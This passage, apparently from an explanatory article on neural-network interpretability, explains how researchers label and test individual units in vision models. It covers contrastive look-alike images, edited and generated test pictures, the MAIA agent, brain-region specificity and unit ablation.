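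Kalibhat and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the activating images and the look-alikes for 115 units or groups of units, and asked which labels described the activating images but not the look-alikes. Workers chose FALCON's labels 86% of the time, compared with 13% for a method called MILAN and 0.1% for Network Dissection. But FALCON had used the same two sets of images to choose its labels, which gave it an advantage.

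Because FALCON uses the network's other units to find look-alikes, it can also drop a correct concept. If several units respond to tables, an image that matches on all but one of them will probably contain a table, and FALCON would then drop "table" even if it were correct.

FALCON also applied to only about 20% of units, because Kalibhat and colleagues required more than ten strongly activating images per unit. They had more success with pairs and larger groups of units, whose shared activating images were easier to describe. *CoSy* (2024), which compared labelling methods, reports that FALCON could explain fewer than 50 units under its original settings.

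### Subtracting what the pair has in common

*Contrastive Semantic Projection*, published in April 2026 by Oussama Bouanani and colleagues, uses look-alikes to label any single unit. It builds on SemanticLens, which averages the CLIP numbers for a unit's most activating images and chooses the label closest to the average. The new method changes what goes into the average:

1. Take the 30 images that activate the unit most.
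2. Pair each with the image that CLIP rates as most similar to it among those that activate the unit less than average.
3. Subtract from each activating image what it shares with its partner.
4. Add up the results, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and choose the label that fits the total best.

If *p* is CLIP's list of numbers for the activating image and *n* is the list for its partner, both scaled to length 1, the third step is

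*v = p − γ (p · n) n*,

where *p · n* is the similarity of the two images and *γ* sets how much to subtract. At *γ* = 0 nothing changes. At *γ* = 1 the result has nothing left in the direction of *n*.

The researchers' opening example is a unit that responds to cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the activating images show cats, and a method that uses only those images may label the unit "cat". To see how subtraction helps, suppose CLIP represented each image with just two numbers, one for cartons and one for cats. A cat in a carton might be (0.6, 0.8) and a cat on its own (0, 1). Before the subtraction, the first image scores 0.8 for "cat" and 0.6 for "carton". The similarity of the two images is 0.8, so subtracting 0.8 × (0, 1) from the first image leaves (0.6, 0), which scores 0 for "cat" and still 0.6 for "carton".

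In one real example, the researchers treated a sparse autoencoder's feature as a unit. Almost all of its most activating images showed spiders, and the other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The look-alikes showed spiders and insects without webs, and the new method chose "spider web". The fifth most activating image supports this label because it showed a web with no spider. Generated pictures also support it, since pictures of spider webs activated the feature strongly while pictures of spiders did not.

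The method can also separate an object from its setting. SemanticLens labeled one unit in a convolutional network "resort area", while the new method labeled it "thatch palm", a tree that often grows at resorts. A researcher needs the same kind of distinction between "table" and "office or kitchen".

### How much the labels improve

To compare the methods, the researchers generated pictures of each label and measured how strongly the pictures activated the unit, as a share of the unit's highest activation in the probing set. Averaged over four networks and three lists of candidate labels, the new method's score was, in relative terms, 14% higher than SemanticLens's and 6% higher than CLIP-Dissect's.

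The table gives averages over the four networks with the original list of labels. The second column shows how often a generated picture of the label activates the unit more than a random photograph does (chance is 0.50). The third shows the correlation between the unit's activation and CLIP-style ratings of how well the label fits real photographs.

| Method | Activation on generated pictures | Generated above random | Correlation on real photographs |
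|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 40.9% | 0.87 | 0.242 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 0.81 | 0.233 |

The improvement nearly disappears in the last column, where Linear Explanations, a method that fits labels to the whole range of a unit's activations, does best. The correlations deserve more weight than the scores on generated pictures, because correlation did best in the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. The results suggest that look-alikes help to find labels that activate a unit strongly but have little effect on how well a label predicts the unit's activity over ordinary photographs. This is as expected, since the method starts from the 30 most activating images.

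The way the look-alikes are used also matters. In one network, the score on generated pictures was 28.2% without them. Scoring each label on both sets of images and subtracting one score from the other raised it only to 29.6%. This method is a softer version of FALCON's rule. Subtracting within each pair raised it to 34.4%.

Bouanani and colleagues also used look-alikes to propose new labels. They gave an image-describing model nine activating images and their nine look-alike partners, and asked it to list what appeared in the first set but not the second. For 200 units, 529 of the 600 resulting labels were different, compared with 390 when the model was given only the activating images. But adding labels from the activating images alone raised scores on generated pictures by 8%, and using the partners as well increased that gain only to about 10%.

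Asking a model only what is missing from the look-alikes overlooks units that respond to an absence. If bathtubs suppress a unit, the look-alikes may well show bathtubs, but the model will not mention them. An easy improvement would be to also ask what the look-alikes contain that the activating images lack.

### Elephant trees

Subtraction can also remove part of the right answer. One feature was active for elephants, and the methods that used only activating images labelled it correctly. Its look-alikes were other animals from the same habitat. Because elephants are animals too, subtracting what the images shared removed much of what identifies an elephant, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. Subtracting half as much (*γ* = 0.5) gave "African elephant". A table detector could have the same problem if its look-alikes showed cupboards and chairs, because tables have much in common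 with other furniture.

No single value of *γ* works everywhere. One network did best with full subtraction, and another with *γ* = 0.9. For a model trained on images of skin lesions, the activating images and their look-alikes had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction removes 92% of the squared length of *p*, and much of what remains may be noise. When the only candidate labels were eight diagnoses, full subtraction gave an average correlation of 0.12, worse than both SemanticLens (0.18) and CLIP-Dissect (0.21). The method did best, at 0.25, with labels proposed from look-alikes and half the subtraction. The researchers have no principled way to choose *γ* in advance.

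A unit that responds only when two things appear together causes a different kind of error. Suppose a unit responds only to cats in cartons. Its look-alikes might show cats without cartons, and the method would then choose "carton", although an empty carton does not activate the unit. The same could happen with the unit from the previous section that responds to tables in offices and kitchens but not in gardens. If its look-alikes showed garden tables, subtraction would remove the table and keep the room.

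### Combinations that no photograph shows

Everything described so far requires photographs with one attribute but not the other. The table below shows how four kinds of unit would respond to such photographs.

| Unit responds to | Table without chair | Chair without table |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | active | quiet |
| Chairs | quiet | active |
| Either one | active | active |
| Only both together | quiet | quiet |

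All four units are active for photographs with both attributes and quiet for photographs with neither, so a probing set with only those two kinds of photograph cannot distinguish between the units. Partial correlation then fails, as it did with the class averages, and the variance inflation factor is infinite. Even when variables are strongly but not perfectly correlated, it may be impossible to change one while the others stay fixed, according to lecture slides from the University of Chicago.

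Look-alikes fail for the same reason. For a unit that detects chairs, a useful look-alike is a room with a table and no chair. If the collection has no such image, every look-alike without a chair also lacks a table. Subtraction can then remove the walls and the floor, but both the table and the chair remain. Which one becomes the label depends on how prominent they are in the pictures and in CLIP's representation of them, neither of which is related to the unit. One example published by Kalibhat and colleagues has no look-alikes, and Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that good ones "may not exist" in small or specialised collections.

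Having only one of the two missing combinations is better than having neither, but it can give false confidence. Suppose that the collection includes cinemas, which have chairs without tables, but no tables without chairs. The unit averages 5 for photographs with both, 0 for cinemas and 0 for photographs with neither. In a regression where the effects of tables and chairs add up, tables will add 5 and chairs will add nothing. But a unit that responds only to tables and chairs together would produce the same averages. Telling the two explanations apart would require photographs of tables without chairs. *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies* makes the similar point that a model can smooth over the gaps in sparse medical data, but no approach properly solves the problem.

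Images with rare combinations of attributes may also be unusual in other ways. For example, many photographs of a table without chairs could be furniture advertisements with a plain background. If the unit responds weakly to these, the reason may be the missing chairs or the missing room. The few such photographs in a large collection may also never be selected as look-alikes, because CLIP may rate a similar kitchen with neither a table nor chairs as closer to the activating image.

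A researcher can search larger collections for the missing combination, such as tables without chairs, ideally in several settings. If such images remain too rare, the researcher can make them, for instance by removing the chairs from photographs that show both.

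## What do edited images and disabled units show?

A researcher who can edit photographs does not have to find a kitchen without a table. They can remove the table from a kitchen that has one, add a table to a bathroom, and record the unit's activation each time. Crossing table (present or absent) with room (kitchen or bathroom) gives four kinds of image. Suppose the unit's average activations are as follows:

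| | Table | No table | Effect of table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Bathroom | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Effect of room | 4.3 | 4.3 | |

A table raises the unit's activity by 0.2 in either room, while a kitchen setting raises it by 4.3 compared with a bathroom. So tables cause a little of the activity, but "table" is a poor label for this unit.

Unedited photographs would make the table seem to affect the unit much more than it does. If 70 of 100 kitchens and 5 of 100 bathrooms had tables, the unit would average 4.7 for photographs with a table and 1.5 for those without. The difference of 3.2 is 16 times the effect of the table itself.

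Editing also makes the comparison more precise, because the researcher compares each photograph with an edited copy of itself. Suppose activations for kitchens have a standard deviation of 2. With 100 kitchens that have tables and 100 different kitchens that do not, the standard error of the difference is 0.28, so an effect of 0.2 would be hard to detect. If the researcher instead edits photographs of 100 kitchens, and the activations before and after editing correlate at 0.95, the standard error is only 0.06. The effect of 0.2 is then statistically significant, though still far smaller than the effect of the room.

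The table's effect might also differ between rooms, which statisticians call an interaction. The interaction is the table's effect in kitchens minus its effect in bathrooms, which here is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. If the average for kitchens without tables were 0.7 instead of 4.8, the interaction would be 4.3 − 0.2 = 4.1. The unit would then need both a table and a kitchen to be strongly active, so "table in a kitchen" would be a better label. The table's average effect would be 2.25, which is wrong for both rooms.

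An interaction can also arise because many units output zero when their total is negative. The invented unit that was active for tables in offices and kitchens but not in gardens adds 2 to its total for a table anywhere. In a garden, this raises the total from −4 to −2, so the unit outputs zero with or without the table. Recording the total would show that the unit gives the table the same weight everywhere, although later layers receive only the output.

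An edit can't separate the effects of things it changes together. Removing the table from an image but leaving the chairs lets a researcher separate their effects, even if tables and chairs always appear together in the photograph collection. But replacing a kitchen with a bathroom changes the stove, cupboards, tiles and bathtub at once. The room effect of 4.3 could come from any of these changes, and finding out which would take further edits.

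### The same test on brain regions

Neuroscientists often look for the brain region that represents a concept by finding the parts that respond most strongly to pictures of it. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, tested whether such regions still respond after the concept has gone from the picture. Their system, BrainTRACE, follows these steps for each of 260 concepts:

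1. Generate 200 pictures of the concept, and another 100 for later testing.
2. Ask a language model for ten related concepts, such as "beach", "wave" and "a man fishing" for "person surfing". Generate pictures of these that do not show the original concept.
3. Edit 50 of the pictures from the first step in up to ten ways each, removing or replacing the concept and changing as little else as possible.
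4. Use another model to check that the concept is absent from the related and edited pictures, and discard those that fail.
5. Predict how strongly each voxel in a person's brain would respond to every picture.

The predictions come from a model trained on brain scans of people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs. The researchers scaled each voxel's responses to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over those photographs.

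They then calculated three scores for each voxel. The activation score is the average response to pictures of the concept. One specificity score subtracts the average response to the ten related pictures that activate the voxel most. The other uses the edits:

*(1/n) Σᵢ [r(xᵢ) − maxⱼ r(xᵢⱼ)]*,

where *r* is the voxel's response, *xᵢ* is one of *n* pictures of the concept, and *xᵢⱼ* is its *j*th edited copy. A positive score means that the voxel usually responds more to the original than to even the most activating edit.

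This test is strict enough that a region can fail it even when the concept affects the region's response. If the responses to ten edits of a picture are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest will on average be 0.77 above their mean. The concept must therefore add more than 0.77 to the response for the score to be positive.

For one participant, Golbari and colleagues tested regions chosen by an earlier method, MindSimulator, which ranks voxels by their predicted response to photographs of a concept. Of the regions with high activation, 73.4% had negative specificity. BrainTRACE, which chooses voxels by specificity, reduced this to 23% and raised the share of concepts with a region that passed from 26.6% to 38.7%. The two BrainTRACE figures add up to only about 62% because it proposes no region when specificity is negative on the pictures used for choosing voxels.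 Of the regions it did propose, about 37% still failed on new pictures.

The earlier method had reported a region for surfing, among other concepts. That region also responded strongly to related pictures and to edited pictures without surfing, so it probably responds to water, people or body posture. The evidence for a text region was much stronger. When the researchers replaced the writing on signs with shapes or paint, leaving the sign and its background in place, the predicted response fell sharply.

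The table gives average scores for each method's 50 best concepts, over four participants. "Measured" means that the responses came from actual brain scans.

| Voxels chosen by | Activation, measured | Specificity, related pictures (predicted) | Specificity, related pictures (measured) | Specificity, edits (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation on generated pictures | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
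| MindSimulator | 1.02 | −0.44 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| BrainTRACE | 1.08 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

BrainTRACE selects for specificity, so it was bound to have some advantage on that measure. But the scores come from new pictures, and the improvement also appears in the measured responses. Its regions also match earlier research. The share of the 100 highest-ranked voxels that lay in areas neuroscientists already associate with the category was 99% for bodies and for written words, 90% for faces and 74% for places.

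The evidence from actual scans is weaker than the evidence from predictions. The researchers compared each region's score for its own concept with its scores for other concepts. At the 5% significance level, 173 of the 260 regions passed this test on predicted responses to related pictures and 101 on predicted responses to edits, but only 47 passed on measured responses to related pictures. One reason for the lower count is that the scanned photographs include few examples of many concepts.

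Nobody was scanned while viewing the edited pictures, so that part of the test depends entirely on the predictive model. The model was trained on ordinary photographs, in which surfers nearly always appear with waves. If it wrongly links a voxel's response to waves instead of surfers, its prediction for a wave without a surfer will also be wrong. Researchers testing a neural network unit can avoid this problem by running the edited image through the network itself.

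Faulty pictures are a problem in either case. Many of BrainTRACE's remaining failures involved broad properties such as sky, reflections and contrasts in lighting. Some pictures that were supposed to lack sky still showed a lot of it, so even a region that responds only to sky would fail the test. Golbari and colleagues also acknowledge that a region that passes may be specific only relative to the alternatives they tried. For example, a region for "person surfing" could pass when tested against beaches, waves and fishermen but still respond to anyone balancing on a board.

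### Testing a label on generated images

Large collections of photographs seldom isolate a given concept, so researchers often test labels for network units on generated images. A widely used method is *CoSy*, which has three steps:

1. Give the proposed label to an image generator and collect the pictures it produces.
2. Record the unit's activation for these pictures and for a control set of ordinary photographs.
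3. Calculate how much more the generated pictures activate the unit.

One score, the AUC, is how often a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. The other is the difference between the two sets' average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control set's activations.

The researchers first checked the method on output units, whose correct labels are known. In four networks, the correct labels had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had averages between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared three labelling methods, INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, on 50 hidden units in each of six networks. In the two networks trained to recognise scenes, labels from INVERT and CLIP-Dissect had average AUCs between 0.82 and 0.94, while MILAN's averaged 0.56 and 0.65. INVERT has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses its labels by AUC. MILAN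 often gives labels that are hard to draw, such as "white areas".

Testing a unit on generated images can expose a label that doesn't fit. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit whose most activating photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". On images generated from each label, the unit's activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat.

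Passing the test is weaker evidence, because generated pictures can reintroduce the usual context. An image generator learns from captioned pictures, and most pictures of tables show furnished rooms. Unless the prompt specifies otherwise, the generator will tend to put the table in such a room, often with chairs. Ji and colleagues note that their pictures may still reflect the generator's training data.

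Consider the unit whose activity rises by 0.2 for a table and 4.3 for a kitchen. Suppose 90 of 100 pictures generated for "table" show kitchens, and the unit responds to every other setting as it does to a bathroom. Its average activity would be about 4.6 for these pictures and about 0.7 for a control set in which one photograph in 20 shows a kitchen. The label "table" would appear to pass easily, although most of the difference comes from the kitchens.

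Close-up pictures remove much of the room, but they can look less like real photographs. *CoSy* compared prompts mainly by how closely the generated pictures resembled real photographs. Close-ups worked well for a collection of objects, while a general prompt such as "photo of" worked better for a collection of scenes. For a scene classifier, the more realistic pictures therefore also keep the setting. A close-up of a table on a plain background might also fail to activate a unit that does respond to tables, because the picture looks unlike the photographs the network learned from.

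A better test would specify both the object and the setting, with prompts such as "a table in a bathroom" and "a kitchen with an empty floor". The control images would then differ from the others mainly in whether they contain a table.

### An agent that makes its own edits

Designing such tests by hand for hundreds of units would take a long time. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which automates the work. It uses GPT-4V, a model that accepts images and text, to write and run short programs that investigate a unit. These programs can retrieve the 15 photographs that activate the unit most, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and record the activations. MAIA then revises its hypothesis and runs more tests until it settles on a label.

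For a unit that seemed to respond to bow ties, for instance, MAIA generated images of bow ties on a pet and on a child. It can also edit an image to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt, or to add antelope horns to a horse, a combination that image collections are unlikely to contain.

The researchers used MAIA to label 100 units in each of three networks. To test a label, they had a language model choose descriptions of pictures that should and should not activate the unit, then generated the pictures and recorded its activations. MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as labels from human experts who used the same tools.

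Since nobody knows the correct labels for hidden units, the team also built 85 artificial units with known behaviour. Some responded to one thing, some to either of two things, and some to one thing only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges compared pairs of labels with the correct answer. They preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53%.

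Another experiment tested whether MAIA could distinguish units that respond to an object from units that respond to its background. The researchers trained a network to recognise four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared against a particular kind of background. In the test images, they changed which breed went with which background. MAIA examined the 50 most informative units in the final layer and picked 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on only those 22 units, using images with the original pairings.

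| Units used | Accuracy with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|
| All 512 (original network) | 73.1% |
| 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen at random from the 50 | 70.5% |
| 23 chosen using MILAN's labels | 78.6% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen using balanced training data | 86.5% |

The 22 units MAIA chose did nearly as well as units chosen using pictures in which breed and background were unrelated, although MAIA had no access to such pictures. This is good evidence that generated and edited images can help separate objects from backgrounds. However, the result supports the selection as a whole, so some of the 22 units may still respond to backgrounds.

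In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) developed a successor that looks for such dependence in whole models. They tested it on 130 models in which they had planted a dependence. One kind detects birds but gives a lower score if the bird is not on a beach. Suppose the score is 0.9 for a bird on a beach, 0.3 for a bird elsewhere and 0.1 whenever there is no bird. A bird then adds 0.8 to the score on a beach and 0.2 elsewhere, and the difference, 0.6, is the interaction.

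The new agent also checks its conclusion by generating pictures that should score high and pictures that should score low, and it starts another round of experiments if the scores do not differ enough. In existing models, it found that CLIP's image encoder relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that an object detector for autonomous driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. But the final check compares the object with and without the suspected attribute, so the object should be present in every picture. Testing whether the background alone is enough would require pictures of empty classrooms.

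Both agents' results depend on which tests they run. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human supervision because it can favour evidence for its first guess and draw conclusions from too few images. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which used MAIA to name features from a sparse autoencoder, describes a likely mistake. MAIA named one feature after a fuel nozzle, but the feature was also active for what look like the handles of chainsaws. "Handled mechanical fixture" would fit both. Replacing the nozzle with another handled tool might have revealed the mistake. Stammer and colleagues say that checking MAIA's names remains an open problem.

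Cost limits how many checks a researcher can run. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), labelling 100 units with MAIA cost about $65 for one network and $116 for another. These figures include repeated runs for the units that got no description the first time, about 10 in the first network and 20 in the second.

### When an edit changes more than the table

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA's editing tool sometimes left the object it was asked to remove, removed the wrong object, or changed too much of the image. Its image generator also had trouble with negative instructions such as "a flagpole without a flag". They therefore told MAIA to request replacements instead of removals, which reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. These tools date from 2022, but BrainTRACE had similar problems with much newer tools.

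Editing failures can make an object's measured effect too small or too large. Suppose a table adds 4.0 to a unit's activation. If the editor leaves the table in place in 20% of the images, the measured effect falls to 3.2. Now suppose the unit responds only to chairs, which add 4.0, and the editor removes the chairs along with the table in 30% of the images. The table will appear to add 1.2, although its true effect is zero. Checking that the table is gone would catch only the first mistake.

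Removing a table from an image, even cleanly, also alters the rest of the image. The editor has to fill the space with floor or wall, and may leave a blurred patch or the table's shadow. The editor must also remove any plate that was on the table, or it will appear to float. Any of these may change the unit's activation.

A researcher can estimate the effect of editing itself by making other edits of a similar size. If removing a table lowers the unit's activation by 0.2 and removing a cupboard of the same size also lowers it by 0.2, the edits give no evidence that the table matters in particular. The researcher can also replace the table with a different one. This redraws the same area but keeps the attribute, so a table detector should stay about as active as before.

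It also helps to edit images in both directions, because adding a table to a kitchen that never had one leaves different traces in the image from removing a table. If both edits change the activation by about the same amount, in opposite directions, the traces are less likely to explain the result.

### Disabling the unit

Edited images can show what causes a unit to activate, but not whether the network uses its activation. Researchers usually test that by disabling the unit (ablation).

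In 2020, Bau and colleagues disabled units in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For each kind of scene, they disabled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy fell. They then disabled groups of units and tested the network on new photographs. The four most important units for ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. According to Feucht and Bau, disabling the snow unit alone reduced accuracy for ski resorts by 9–10%.

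| Units disabled | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The accuracy figures for ski resorts are balanced accuracies. If the network almost never mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. The pattern was similar for other scenes. Disabling the 20 most important units for a scene reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while disabling the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

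These results show that the network relies on a small group of units for each scene, but these units also help it recognise other scenes. Disabling the 20 ski resort units lowered accuracy over all scenes by 0.7 percentage points. Ski resorts are one of 365 equally common classes, so misclassifying every ski resort image would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. More than half of the lost accuracy must therefore have come from other scenes, probably including other snowy ones.

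Bau and colleagues concluded that the object detection they had found in these units was not spurious. The ablation supports this conclusion by showing that the units matter to the network, but it provides little support for the particular labels. If the "snow" unit actually responded to any bright, smooth slope, disabling it would also make the network worse at recognising ski resorts. Ji and colleagues likewise point out that ablation can show which units a network relies on, but not whether a description of a unit is correct.

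A fall in accuracy for one class is also class-level evidence. Suppose that disabling the unit in the office and kitchen example reduces accuracy by 12 percentage points for offices, 9 for kitchens and 0 for bathrooms. These drops have a correlation of 0.97 with the class-level column for tables, but they have the same correlation with the columns for chairs and for the lack of a bathtub.

Disabling a unit also tends to reduce accuracy on the classes that activate it, which the activations already show. Setting an activation to zero changes nothing for a photograph where it was already zero, so a unit that is silent for bathrooms cannot be needed to recognise them. Bau and colleagues found that the units important for a class were mostly those whose activity correlated positively with it. Disabling units adds information about how later layers use their activity, but it cannot separate attributes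 that the same classes share.

A small fall doesn't prove that a unit is unused either. Several units in this network had the same label, such as "airplane", and disabling one may make little difference if others carry similar information.

A researcher can combine ablation with editing to test whether later layers use the unit's response to tables. Suppose the network's score for "kitchen" is 8.0 for a photograph with a table and 6.0 for an edited copy without it. The researcher runs the original photograph again but replaces the unit's activation with its value from the edited copy. If the score falls to 6.5, then 1.5 points of the original 2.0-point difference depend on the unit's response to the table. Huang and Chang made a similar replacement in their shape-counting network. Because only the table in one photograph has changed, the result no longer depends on which attributes kitchens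 have in common, but it still depends on the quality of the edit.

### Adding and removing objects in generated scenes

A network that generates images has objects in its output, unlike a scene classifier, so Bau and colleagues repeated their experiments on generative adversarial networks, which learn to turn random numbers into realistic images. Units in these networks are active before the image exists, so a label such as "tree" describes what a unit helps to produce rather than something it detects.

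In a network trained on pictures of churches, the researchers used IoU to find the 20 units whose activity best matched the location of trees. Setting all 20 to zero reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. This supports the label much more directly than a fall in accuracy for churches would, because the trees became fewer and smaller while their usual surroundings stayed. Nearly half the tree pixels remained, though, so other units must also help to draw trees, and the experiment does not show what each of the 20 does alone.

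The researchers also added doors by setting 20 "door" units to a high value at a chosen place in the image. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the building. The same activations produced almost no doors in trees or in the sky. In the crossed design, this is a strong interaction between the units and the setting. The units help to draw a door where the rest of the scene allows one, and someone who tested them only on buildings would have missed this condition.
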